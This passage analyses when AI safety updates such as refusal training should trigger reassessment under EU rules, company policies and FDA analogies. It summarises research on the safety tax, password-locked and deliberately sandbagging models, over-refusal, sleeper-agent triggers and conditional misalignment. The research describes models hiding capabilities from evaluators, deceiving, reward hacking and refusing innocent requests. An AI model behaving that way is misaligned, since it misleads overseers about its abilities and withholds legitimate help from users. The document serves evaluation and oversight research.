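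Developers could specify in advance some of the changes that would require a full assessment. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to set out the foreseeable conditions under which the case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. A developer could write, for example, that it will carry out a full assessment after any refusal update that raises a dangerous capability score by more than 2 points or the refusal rate on ordinary medical questions by more than 5 points. Refusal updates within those limits would be exempt because of their measured effects, and the AI Office would see the limits before the developer relied on them. The exemption could not override the other grounds in Measure 7.6, but it would give "materially" a meaning that an outsider could check.

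Nearly all of these duties fall on the original developer. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Adding or removing refusals takes far less computation than that, so neither a hospital that adds them to a downloaded model nor someone who removes them would have to reassess the model under these rules.

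### Enforcement and guidance since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties, including by fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests dealt with safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A similarly safe or safer model is exempt from some of the duties on external evaluation and monitoring, so a developer that has claimed this status may soon have to defend that claim.

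The AI Office may work out many questions of interpretation with individual companies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office regards "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and that these may intensify now that it has enforcement powers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission is guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. The time allowed matters a great deal for a safety patch.

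The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the part of the Code on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose of the rule and general principles such as proportionality. A lawyer might approach refusal updates the same way, although the report does not discuss them. The ordinary meaning of Measure 7.6 points towards a full assessment of such an update, while purpose and proportionality point towards something lighter.

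The chapter's drafters expected gaps of this kind and, in a statement included in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, called on the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on compliance as circumstances change. The signatories also discuss the Code with the AI Office through a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 meeting at which the office explained how data on a model's use after release can support risk assessment. Such data could reveal rare faults in a patch that a developer had to release quickly.

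The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in law enforcement. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a substantial modification to such a system may require a new conformity assessment. This test also depends on how much has changed, and it has no stated exception for changes meant to improve safety.

### What triggers retesting under company policies

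OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon have signed the Code, but they also have their own policies, which apply outside Europe too. Most of these policies tie retesting to an increase in capability.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of 2025 is the clearest example. In it, the company promises to retest before major updates that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities." Amazon has to judge whether an update could do this before it tests the updated model, so it decides whether to retest based on a forecast.

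Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach. Under the September 2025 framework, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and reassesses later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A version that performs the same but refuses more, or one that has become less honest, would not meet either condition.

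The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how the company offers a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. This second trigger is broader because it does not depend on the model becoming more capable. But it still concerns the conditions of deployment, whereas refusal training changes the model itself.

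Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. The time limit could have brought safety training into the next assessment. In 2026 the company rewrote the policy around periodic Risk Reports, which also makes the schedule matter more than how any one update is labeled.

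None of these triggers depends on the developer's motive. But in practice, a rule triggered only by higher capability will exempt most safety changes, and the developer need not show that the model's behaviour and safeguards are still acceptable after the change. The bound on capability supports such a rule only for thresholds the model has not yet crossed. For signatories of the EU Code, Measure 7.6 covers part of this gap by counting changes in propensity as well as capability.

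### US state laws on modified models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest companies must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

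The law leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" mostly to the developer. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. One company could count any further training above a certain cost, while another could count only training that raises capability. The phrase covers changes that make a model safer as well as those that make it riskier, so extensive harmlessness fine-tuning could qualify even if its only aim was safety, though training on a few thousand refusal examples probably would not.

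SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and does not prescribe a fixed set of tests after each update. It does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that commits in its framework to running behavioural tests after every change to the weights takes on a legal duty it would not otherwise have. This creates a somewhat perverse incentive for developers to reduce their legal risk by promising less.

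The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. The state later amended the act to follow California's law closely, so the question of what counts as a substantial modification is likely to arise there too. A developer that wants to treat refusal updates as minor would do well to use the same definition of "substantial modification" in both states and to explain why an update with unexpected side effects would probably still meet it.

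### The FDA's exemption for cybersecurity patches

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a medical device exemption very similar to the one proposed for AI. Before selling many kinds of device, a maker must send the agency a 510(k) submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A significant change to the device can require a new submission. The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, exempts a change if its sole purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity and it has no other effect on the software or the device. The maker can then document its reasoning and release the patch without a new 510(k).

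The maker must still do the analysis and testing needed to confirm that the change has no other effect. If the maker finds another effect, it must work through the rest of the guidance as it would for any other change. The exemption therefore depends on both the motive for the change and its effect, and it removes only the need for a submission to the regulator.

The rest of the guidance is stricter about safety changes. A maker generally needs a new submission if a change adds or alters a risk control for a situation that could cause significant harm. For example, the maker of a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein can probably use the exemption to repair a weakness in the pump's encryption, but it probably needs a new clearance to add a new upper limit on the dose, even though the limit is a safety measure. A badly set limit could withhold a drug that a patient needs.

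Refusal training is more like the dose limit than the encryption repair, because it changes what the product does for its users and can withhold something useful, such as an answer about drug doses. Under an approach like the FDA's, a developer would have to show more than a good motive to skip reassessment.

The pump's engineers can replace the encryption code, confirm that the dosing code is identical to the old version, and test the points where the two connect. An AI developer cannot do the same after refusal training, because the training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and no one can identify a separate part that handles medical advice and show that it is unchanged. The developer can only test the model's behaviour, so "no other effect" has to mean no other effect that a reasonable set of tests could find, and the choice of tests matters much more than it does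 for the pump. A separate safety classifier is closer to the encryption code, because adding one does not change the model's weights.

### Drug warnings and review after release

Drug makers in the United States normally need the FDA's approval before they make a major change to a label. An exception known as "changes being effected" lets a maker add or strengthen a warning once the FDA has received its application, if newly acquired information supports the change. The agency reviews the new label afterwards and can reject it. A maker that wants to weaken a warning generally has to get approval first.

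The exception can also weaken a maker's excuse for delay. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the maker. The US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the drug's label did not bar her lawsuit, in part because the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to blame a testing requirement when it leaves a known flaw unfixed.

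For an urgent safety fix, this order of events is more practical than the one in Measure 7.6. The developer would notify the regulator, explain which flaw it was fixing, submit the results of its quick tests and release the patch. A fuller review would follow within a fixed time. A rule could limit this route to changes that tighten safeguards, so that a developer could not use it to loosen a classifier.

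The analogy is limited, however, because a new warning does not change the drug and so cannot make it more toxic. The closest equivalents for an AI model are a notice to users or a tighter restriction on who may use it. Refusal training is more like a small change to the drug's formula meant to reduce a side effect. A developer that released such a change before review would need to keep the previous version, watch for unexpected behaviour and be ready to switch back. If it publishes the weights, it cannot switch back, so the case for reviewing the change first is stronger.

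## Experiments on whether safety training removes capabilities or hides them

An exemption based on effect needs one score from before the safety change and another from after it, and refusals can make the two impossible to compare. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 hazardous questions correctly. After refusal training, it declines 60 of them and answers 28 of the other 40 correctly, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 70 per cent. Testers who count each refusal as an error will report a fall from 70 per cent to 28 per cent. If each question has four possible answers, that is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the model appears to know almost nothing about the subject.

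Testers could leave out the refusals and report 70 per cent, but this works only if the model refuses easy and hard questions at the same rate. Suppose the model can still answer the same 70 of the 100 questions but refuses 60. If it can answer all 60 of the questions it refuses, it gets 10 of the remaining 40 right and scores 25 per cent. If it refuses the 30 it can't answer and 30 that it can, it scores 100 per cent with the same capability.

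### How evaluators handle refusals

Testers can avoid refusals by asking milder questions, as Bowen and colleagues did with chemistry. This measures related knowledge, but a model may know the chemistry and still be poor at guiding someone through a synthesis. A very cautious tester could count every refusal as correct, which gives 88 per cent in the example, but this would put many harmless models over a danger threshold. Testing a helpful-only model is usually better, because it attempts all 100 questions.

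Developers have done this inconsistently. According to Bowen and colleagues, Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not say how often it still refused. Google ran its dangerous capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only on the version with safeguards. It said refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused. OpenAI published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. A published refusal rate would at least let an outsider work out the possible range, which is 28 to 88 per cent in the example.

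A comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, lists helpful-only variants among the methods used in Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final biological or chemical tests on the same version they released. Testing the released version is clearly good practice for behaviour and safeguards, but capability tests on it can understate what the model can do, because that version refuses some requests.

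### Evidence that capability survives

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of school and professional exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). The average score was 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 per cent after.

GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal before launch. Asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, an early version gave the steps and a chemical scheme. The launch version refused, after OpenAI had collected extra training data on refusing such requests.

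GPT-4 also got worse in a way that the exam average did not measure. Before the extra training, it was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer generally matched the probability that the answer was correct. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gave with 80 per cent confidence should have been right. After the training, its confidence matched its accuracy considerably less well on a sample of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Someone who relied on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would have been worse off, even though its exam results were no worse.

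This is decent evidence that one company's training left general knowledge intact. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because ordinary exams contain few questions that a model would refuse, and an average score can hide a loss in one subject. Human feedback also rewarded both helpful and safe answers, so gains from training for helpfulness could have hidden losses from training for safety.

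Bowen and colleagues took the opposite approach, fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only. The models then refused far less often, but their accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions held steady. Learning to refuse had evidently not removed the models' chemistry knowledge.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Other experiments have found that safety training does reduce some capabilities, an effect researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. A small loss remained even with the best remedies.

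Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct. They fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal follows every harmful question with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. SafeChain instead has long reasoning that varies with the question.

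They then tested the models on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). They also asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to judge the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
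| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it cut average accuracy by nearly half and left the model reasoning worse than the one its developers had started from. The training took ten minutes on eight chips. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Its drop on AIME24 amounts to only three of the test's 30 problems, but accuracy also fell on the other two tests.

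Two more reasoning models had similar results on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point and modestly reduced its harmful answers, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points with SafeChain and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

The results have serious limits. All three models share the same Qwen base. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and they accept that their findings may not carry over to large developers' training, which also includes reinforcement learning.

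It is also unclear how much capability the training removed. A model that has practised thinking in a single sentence will probably do badly at competition mathematics even if it can still produce long reasoning when pushed. The accuracy figures don't separate refusals from wrong answers, and the researchers did not try to restore the lost performance. Whether the capability was removed or hidden hardly matters to ordinary users, who get worse answers either way, but it matters a lot in a dangerous capability test because an attacker would try to draw out any capability that remained.

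Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) combines a warm-up stage with reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples. It defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance compared with the model before safety training, which covers both hidden and lost ability. The size of the tax seems to depend heavily on the data and the method, so a developer that found no loss after its last safety update can't assume the next update will cause none.

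### Password-locked models

Researchers test whether safety training has removed a capability or hidden it by trying to restore the model's performance with too little help to teach the skill from scratch. If one worked example raises a model's score on a varied set of coding problems by 30 points, the model almost certainly had most of the skill already.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines the distinction in terms of prompts. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a whole French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the skill. Under this definition, it is hard to prove that a capability is absent.

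The team, from Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge, needed models whose hidden abilities it already knew. It trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model on ordinary prompts and a strong model on prompts containing a password. The resulting models performed well with the password and poorly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

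On coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

When Greenblatt and colleagues used a mediocre model's answers as demonstrations, the locked models improved but did not reach their full performance, no matter how many examples they were given. The researchers note that this weakens conclusions from tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

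Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It rewards correct answers, so the model has to produce some first. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated was hardly ever right.

These locks were artificial and probably easy to open. The researchers had not tried to make them resist further training. When they built very small models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. The experiment still set a useful standard for elicitation methods, because a method that can't recover a skill researchers know is there is unlikely to be reliable for finding skills they don't know about.

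### The sandbagging auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the problem harder by setting two teams of researchers against each other. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which of them were deliberately underperforming. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, conducted the study, and FAR.AI and Anthropic took part.

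Two of the five models were sandbaggers, both made from Llama-3.3-70B. The red team trained the first, Cedar, to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on almost everything unless a password appeared. The second, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed normally. The other three models were benign but odd: one overused double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

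In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used linear probes to look for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three benign models to be malign, and said it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, although Cedar was malign.

Reading transcripts didn't expose Cedar because it made the same kinds of mistakes as a genuinely weak model. Prompting also failed, since benign models improved with new prompts too, sometimes by more than Cedar did. The probes did better, pointing to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

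In the second phase, the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It mainly fine-tuned each model on one correct solution to a task from the test, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, in line with how much it had been holding back, and the team correctly identified it as underperforming on purpose. The team also correctly judged one benign model to be benign, but it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks and wrongly judged it benign too. Overall, it classified two of the five models correctly. When the researchers later trained Oak on the hacking tasks, its hacking score rose by about 35 points.

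The same method sometimes raised the scores of benign models, in two cases by 10 points. These false positives make it a poor way to detect deliberate underperformance, but they hardly matter in a dangerous capability test. The tester wants the highest score the model can reach and does not need to know whether a low score was deliberate.

Two other kinds of training were much less effective. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, because it was holding back only on hacking. The blue team also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, roughly as developers do to make a helpful-only model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved and most got worse. Earlier studies had sometimes recovered hidden performance this way, though often with training data closer to the test.

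This is a problem for a developer that relies on a helpful-only model. If safety training has also taught the model to give weak answers without openly refusing, removing the refusals won't fix the weak answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally cause this problem through training that targets only explicit refusals.

The games were small, with one blue team and ten models, five of them in an easier trial round. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so neither sandbagger had to reason its way to it. A model that reasoned its way there might be easier to catch by reading its reasoning, but its underperformance might also be harder to train away than a password lock. The study provides no evidence that ordinary refusal training produces a model like Cedar, but it does show that a large gap between a model's score and its ability can go unnoticed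 even when its answers are examined thoroughly.

### Results from 2026

Asking models whether they are holding back has not worked well. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the institute's models and several ordinary ones a set of yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, before anyone had trained it to sandbag, falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 6.

Another method comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians need to detect patients who fake memory loss. Guessing on a test with four options per question gives an average score of about 25 per cent. With 100 questions, the chance of guessing 10 or fewer correctly is below one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to do badly. The test failed to detect their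 deliberate underperformance because they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats this position preference as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

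*Propensities Please* (2026) points out the more basic problem that testers can recognise underperformance only if they know what the model is capable of, which they may not. In its sandbagging test, a model answers data-analysis questions after being warned that it will lose some of its abilities if it gets too many right. A low score means little unless the testers know how well the model does without the warning. The same is true of a score after refusal training.

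Methods for finding hidden ability can also help people hide it. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) gives auditors a way to design interventions that bring out withheld capability, and warns that a bad actor could use the same causal model to train sandbagging that resists those interventions. Much of this work uses small open models or models that researchers built to sandbag. It doesn't establish how often safety training hides abilities in the largest current models.

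### Consequences for an exemption

A lower score after a safety change is therefore not evidence of lower capability. In the opening example, suppose the developer later finds that the model refuses too many innocent questions and retrains it, so that it declines only 20 of the 100. With accuracy still at 70 per cent on the questions it answers, the model now gets 56 right. Its score has doubled from 28, but its dangerous capability has not changed. If the developer instead adds refusals until the model declines 80 questions, the score falls to 14, again with no change in capability.

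As the earlier example with a safety margin showed, a first test on a refusing model can't show whether that model was already over the danger threshold. The same uncertainty applies to every later version, however harmless the changes in between, so none of them can be exempted until the developer runs the missing helpful-only test.

A fall in the helpful-only score is harder to interpret, because the loss may be real. Suppose safety training reduces the score from 70 to 40, about the size of drop that Huang and colleagues found with DirectRefusal. If the danger threshold is 60, the developer might want to treat the model as below it and relax its safeguards. The developer should keep using 70 unless it has seriously tried and failed to restore the old performance, including by training on correct demonstrations. An ability that ten minutes of fine-tuning can remove may well return after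 a similar amount. A drop of this size in ordinary tasks would also be a reason to refuse an exemption based on effect, since the update would have made the product much worse for legitimate users.

Ideally, the first capability test should include training the model on demonstrations. The experience with Oak suggests that the developer needs a demonstration for each kind of dangerous task, because unlocking one may leave another hidden. This is practical for hacking challenges and exam questions, which have answers that testers can check. An open-ended biology research project may have no correct demonstration to train on, so a developer would need a much wider safety margin before relying on a low score there to skip the next test.

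## Experiments on behaviour that safety training did not target

Safety training can change how a model behaves in situations that have little to do with the problem it was meant to fix, even when capability scores stay the same. GPT-4's poorer calibration after training on human feedback was a fairly mild case. An exemption based on a change's effect needs quick tests that would reveal such side effects, and experiments can show which tests would have worked. Some researchers have applied safety training to ordinary models, and their results give a rough idea of how often side effects occur. Others deliberately gave a model a fault and then tried to train it away. Their experiments show how a fault can escape notice, but not how common such faults are.

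### Replacing refusals with partial answers

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, so the wording of a question can matter more than what the answer would contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. The model gave a full answer when asked in neutral terms for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the same request sounded more like a plan to do harm.

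Their alternative rewards the model for the content of its answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. To illustrate with invented scores, a full and clearly dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the operational details might score 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.54. The training therefore pushes the model towards partial answers, or towards refusals that suggest a safe alternative.

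OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing, so the model gives general answers to some questions it used to refuse.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and another model graded the answers. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the refusal version on the rest. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point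 scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal version.

The safe-completion version regressed in one respect, giving unsafe answers slightly more often to openly malicious requests for help with illicit behaviour. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe, because the new training generally made unsafe answers less harmful.

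These are good results, but the change still affects what the product tells people about dangerous biology. A capability test on a helpful-only model would not detect this effect. A count of refusals would detect a change but could easily mislead, because a model that refuses less often may also give fewer dangerous answers. Grading the content of the answers is the quick check that works here.

Even that check would not show whether someone could combine several permitted partial answers into a usable procedure. The experiment doesn't show this either, because the graders scored each answer separately. Testing it would take longer conversations in which a person or an AI agent asks follow-up questions. A developer that relies on its safeguards to stop a model from giving serious help with a biological weapon should run such a test before making this kind of change.

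OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5, which did much better than o3 on the same tests. Among unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 42.7 per cent of o3's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the safety training.

### Ten separate fixes and a loss of instruction following

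*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a much wider range of fixes. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten failures, such as deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents worked on five open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempted fix took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

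A fix was disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's score on any of three capability tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions). The best fix for each of the ten failures also reduced that failure on a test the agents had never seen.

All ten fixes passed the capability check, yet the IFEval score fell after every one. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points after five of the fixes, including those for deception and jailbreaks. The mathematics score fell by 10 points after the fix for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and by 5 after the fix for social bias. The general knowledge score held steady or improved after eight of the fixes.

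The check missed these losses because it used only 200 IFEval prompts and rejected a fix only if the 95 per cent confidence intervals before and after did not overlap. Suppose a model follows the instructions on 120 of 200 prompts before a fix and on 100 afterwards, a drop from 60 to 50 per cent. The intervals run from about 53 to 67 per cent and from 43 to 57 per cent, so they overlap and the fix passes. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check could catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Catching a 5-point drop by the same rule would take about 1,500 prompts.

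A developer could learn more from the same 200 prompts by comparing the two versions prompt by prompt. Suppose the model in the example now fails 30 prompts that it used to pass and passes 10 that it used to fail. If the fix had made no difference, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would occur by chance about once in 900 trials. This comparison needs no further testing, because the developer already has both sets of answers.

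IFEval scores fell after all ten fixes. If the changes had been random noise, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because some fixes started from the same model, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. It also helps to look at several updates together, because a rule that judges each safety change separately could approve all ten without anyone noticing the pattern.

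The agents had foreseen one likely cause of the drop in instruction following. The winning fix for deception trains a model to stick to what it believes when a user adds pressure to a question, such as the offer of a tip. The agent describing this fix warned that a crude version could teach the model to ignore anything added to a question, including a harmless request about format. The agent added training examples to prevent this, but instruction following still fell, and a test of honesty alone would have shown the improvement in honesty but missed the drop.

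### Over-refusal and trade-offs between fixes

The separate runs could not show whether fixing one failure made another worse, because each measured only the failure it targeted. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. This time the agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. An automated auditor held 548 conversations with each new version, inventing situations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

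Serious trade-offs were very rare. Among the versions the researchers scored, 116 of 340 for the smaller model and 141 of 227 for the larger improved on all ten behaviours. Many of the others got slightly worse on at least one behaviour. Resistance to requests for harmful help declined most often, in 135 versions of the smaller model and 51 of the larger. But only two versions, both of the smaller model, had a drop on any behaviour that was too large to attribute to chance.

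This is the best evidence here that safety fixes need not undermine one another. It is limited because the agents were trying to improve all ten behaviours and knew that a clear loss on any of them would disqualify a fix. The effects on behaviours outside the list are unknown. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

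The usual side effect was over-refusal, which contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for the smaller model and 84 of the 90 for the larger. One rejected version of the smaller model scored more than twice as high for safety as the version eventually chosen, but it refused far more innocent requests. The researchers would have chosen it if they had not checked how the models handled innocent requests.

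Testing a model only on harmful requests would not reveal over-refusal, and could hide it. In another experiment, agents trained a small model to resist jailbreaks while watching a single benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the fixes that passed an over-refusal check closed about 29 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while those that failed the check closed 80 per cent. Across these experiments, the share of innocent requests that a model answered fell as low as 6 per cent, against a required 58 per cent.

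Both winning models in the ten-behaviour experiment barely passed the over-refusal check, as one would expect when someone keeps adjusting a fix until it passes. If an exemption allows a small loss, developers will tend to use the whole allowance, perhaps without meaning to. The final check should therefore use questions that were not used to develop the fix.

A fix can even worsen the behaviour it targets. Chen and colleagues audited a low-ranked method for reducing deception that had slightly improved benchmark scores. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have called this a small safety improvement. But in open-ended conversations, the model was significantly more deceptive than the model without this training, rating 8.1 against 7.5 on a ten-point scale where higher is worse.

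The researchers also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve it and found about 2,400 examples that brought the early version's audit score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Training on these examples did not make any of the ten failures significantly worse or measurably increase over-refusal. Safety training without measured side effects therefore seems possible on a strong model, at least when someone searches for it and discards the attempts that fail.

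### Faults that remain under particular conditions

In the artificial experiments, researchers know what is wrong with the model because they put it there. The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour) sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better and hide the behaviour.

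Later work found a similar result without a deliberate trigger. If a developer fine-tunes a model to write insecure code without warning the user, the model may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o in this way and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

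They tested the model on eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. After the full repair, it gave almost no malicious answers. When they also told it to format its answers as a string in the Python programming language, which resembled the original training, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, or about 10 of 2,400 answers over the three training runs. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no malicious answers.

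The number is small, and the repair clearly helped a great deal, but the standard test still underestimated the model's misalignment. The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the good and bad data from the start. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, 22.3 per cent of answers were misaligned under the formatting instruction, compared with less than 0.4 per cent without the instruction.

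A quick test would have detected both problems if it had included the right cue. At a rate of 0.41 per cent, 800 answers give about a 96 per cent chance of at least one malicious answer. But the right cue is hard to choose. Dubiński and colleagues knew that the bad data was code, whereas a developer whose training data accidentally contains a few bad examples may not know they are there. A precaution that takes little effort is to ask the same behavioural questions in several formats, including code, documents and tasks with tools.

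Changing the format may not be enough if the developer never tests the model on longer tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that chat-based safety training improved a misaligned model's behaviour in chat-like tests, but problems remained in agent tasks. Dubiński and colleagues treat this result as another case of conditional misalignment.

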